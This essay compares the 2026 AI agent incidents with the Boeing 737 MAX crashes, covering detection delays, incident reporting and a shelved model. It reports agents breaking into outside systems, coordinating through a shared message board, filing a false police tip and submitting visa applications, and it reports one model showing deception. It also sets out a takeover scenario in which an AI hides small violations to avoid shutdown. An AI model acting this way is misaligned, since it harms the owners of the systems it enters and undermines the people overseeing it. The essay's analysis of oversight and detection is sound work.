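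China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time they show the nose too high, and never to overpower the pilot. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

This repair was possible because investigators independent of Boeing recovered the flight recorders, regulators could keep nearly 400 aircraft grounded, and engineers could trace both crashes to one function and rewrite it.

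AI developers have plenty of records. After the first incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Airlines have far less detail about their pilots' thinking, but a flight recorder measures what the aircraft did regardless of what the pilots believed or intended. The most revealing part of a transcript is often the model's reasoning, which can omit a shortcut the model took.

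Independent investigation is weaker. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the warning signs in May and June, which matter most for deciding whether the attack could have been prevented. A government investigator could choose its own dates, but it would need to be independent of politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

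A regulator could take a model out of service much as it grounds an aircraft, provided the model runs only on its developer's computers, but repairing the model is harder. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of a service that stores software for its researchers. The company took the service offline, removed the password the agents had shared, blocked the weaknesses they had used, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board by a different method.

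Boeing changed the function that had pushed the nose down, whereas OpenAI's first repair closed some routes to the internet but did not change the agents' tendency to look for them. OpenAI has since planned changes to its training as well as its security, which is the right response if training helped cause the problem.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The combination may have been unusual, but the individual circumstances were not. The agent with the spreadsheet also had an impossible task. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it, and the message board grew partly out of that note.

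### How long the incidents went unnoticed

People learn of an air crash within hours, but the AI incidents of 2026 took much longer to become known, and the developer was not always the first to notice.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |
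| Visa applications on a government website | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| First three Claude break-ins | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August | By 9 September |

Sources disagree about the first row. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters, in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI. Two of Reuters' sources dated the discovery to 16 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, while OpenAI dates it to 20 July. Either date means OpenAI took days to find out. On 17 July, the company asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, which suggests it did not yet know its agents were responsible.

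OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. A monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using the message board but decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The false police tip took longer to find. Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, dates its submission to 18 July. Anthropic discovered it about ten weeks later. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), so 81 days passed before the police knew who had sent it.

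Such delays let failures repeat. Anthropic's model submitted one visa application in May and 19 more in August. If the company had found the first within two months, it might have prevented the rest. None of the applications went through, but a more serious mistake could have repeated just as easily.

OpenAI's delay was the shortest partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about the first Claude break-ins had not noticed them. A developer that relies on complaints from victims will therefore be slowest to discover the failures that victims do not notice.

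The January incident in the table took the longest to find. Developers may have become faster at finding incidents, because Anthropic started searching seriously only in July. But part of the apparent improvement comes from when the list was made, since an incident in September that takes seven months to discover will not appear on any list until April 2027.

### A duty to report, without a penalty

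After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It called this obligation "not optional" but did not explain in its statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

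The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

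Incident counts are hard to interpret without common reporting rules. California's count of 80 incidents at OpenAI is alarming, but its significance depends on how serious most of them were and how many tests OpenAI ran. Aviation regulators can compare crashes with flights. Anthropic's first review allows a similar calculation, because it found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's 80 incidents may come from many more runs, or from a broader definition of an incident.

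Anthropic's disclosures also have gaps. In a letter published by his office (2026), Rep. Casar complained that the company had not released its logs or said how often its internally used models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Until companies use the same definitions, a developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results may look more dangerous than one that does neither.

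### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best example of correction before harm is OpenAI's decision, confirmed on 28 September, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

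OpenAI gave up a product launch because of test results alone, without waiting for a member of the public to be hurt. This compares well with the FAA's decision in 2018 to keep the 737 MAX flying after a fatal crash. It also shows that alignment tests can still find faults serious enough to stop a release, even though models often recognise that they are being tested.

However, no law required OpenAI to act. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives the company credit but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone. A rival under more financial pressure might have released the same model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even if it passed the same tests, that would not prove that the company had removed the fault.

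### The case that warnings will continue

Those who expect harm to stay limited can point out that other people's defences prevented much of the damage in 2026. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents itself. A spam filter caught the false police tip. When Claude published a malicious software package, the registry's security system automatically removed it after about an hour, though 15 computers had already run it. These defences did not depend on anyone understanding the models' goals, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise this kind of defence so strongly.

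Early incidents have also led to corrections elsewhere. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. In September, California's governor ordered new safety rules in response to the incidents, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

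The actions disclosed in October are not good evidence that incidents are becoming milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates them as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins, but some of them happened at about the same time as the break-ins.

This case is weaker because many of the defences faced agents that made little effort to hide. Claude got into its victims' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and at least two victims still noticed nothing.

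### The case that they will not

A more capable system with a wrong goal might avoid small violations because they would reveal that goal. Suppose developers catch half of all small violations and shut down any system they catch. A system that committed five would have about a 3% chance of still running. If it needed to keep running to achieve something larger, it would do better to behave well until it was ready.

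Current agents have not behaved like this. They left messages on a shared board for weeks and made thousands of failed attempts to break into systems, so they were either not planning that far ahead or not very good at it. This is evidence against sudden, unannounced failure in the models of 2026, but much weaker evidence about later models.

Developers may also remove the signs of a wrong goal without correcting the goal itself. This can happen without any planning by the model, because training that penalises every violation a monitor catches leaves the violations the monitor misses. OpenAI's repairs in early July are a small example of fixing a symptom, although they changed the agents' surroundings rather than their training.

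Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, is a prominent defender of this second worry. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in control and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

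Christiano expects warning signs before a disaster, and thinks recent events are roughly what people should expect to see shortly before something very bad happens. He worries that the response will be inadequate. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and doubted that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. By Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better grading and fewer reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

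He also questions whether people would agree on what was happening. Regulators around the world reached the same conclusion within days of the second 737 MAX crash. But an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and create confusion about whether the AI, a company or a government was to blame (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Christiano's probabilities are an expert's judgments, whereas the FAA could base its estimate of 15 crashes on a known fault and fleet. His broader claim about repairs is easier to assess, and the events of early July give it some support.

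### What future incidents could show

A fall in the number of incidents would not settle the disagreement, because both sides could predict one. Developers might have corrected their models' goals, or the models might have become better at avoiding notice. Three years without a takeover would not settle it either. Someone today might give equal weight to Christiano's 50% estimate of the risk and to a 1% estimate. If development continues at full speed until late 2029 and no takeover happens, that person should still give Christiano's estimate about a one-third weight.

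Other patterns would be more informative. If the optimistic view is right, milder incidents of the same kind will precede each serious one, as they did at OpenAI in May and June. Corrections will also carry over to situations nobody trained for, and developers will catch most incidents within hours. The pessimistic view would gain support if developers kept finding serious incidents in old logs while test results improved, or if a major failure had no recorded precursor despite a thorough search.

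Researchers could estimate how many incidents remain hidden with a method ecologists use to count fish. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* incidents, and *m* of them appear in both, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins. Its wider search found the same three and a fourth, so the estimate is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests none are missing.

The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every incident is equally easy to find. Anthropic's two searches probably violate both assumptions, because each relied on AI agents to read transcripts and the company designed the second search after learning of the fourth incident. Both searches could have missed a well-hidden incident.

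An outside investigator could better estimate how many incidents a developer has missed by secretly planting invented ones in its logs. If the developer's search found 15 of 20 planted incidents and six real ones, the best guess would be that there were eight real incidents, two of them still undiscovered. The planted incidents would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, so the investigator should include some in which the model's written reasoning looks innocent and only its actions reveal the problem.
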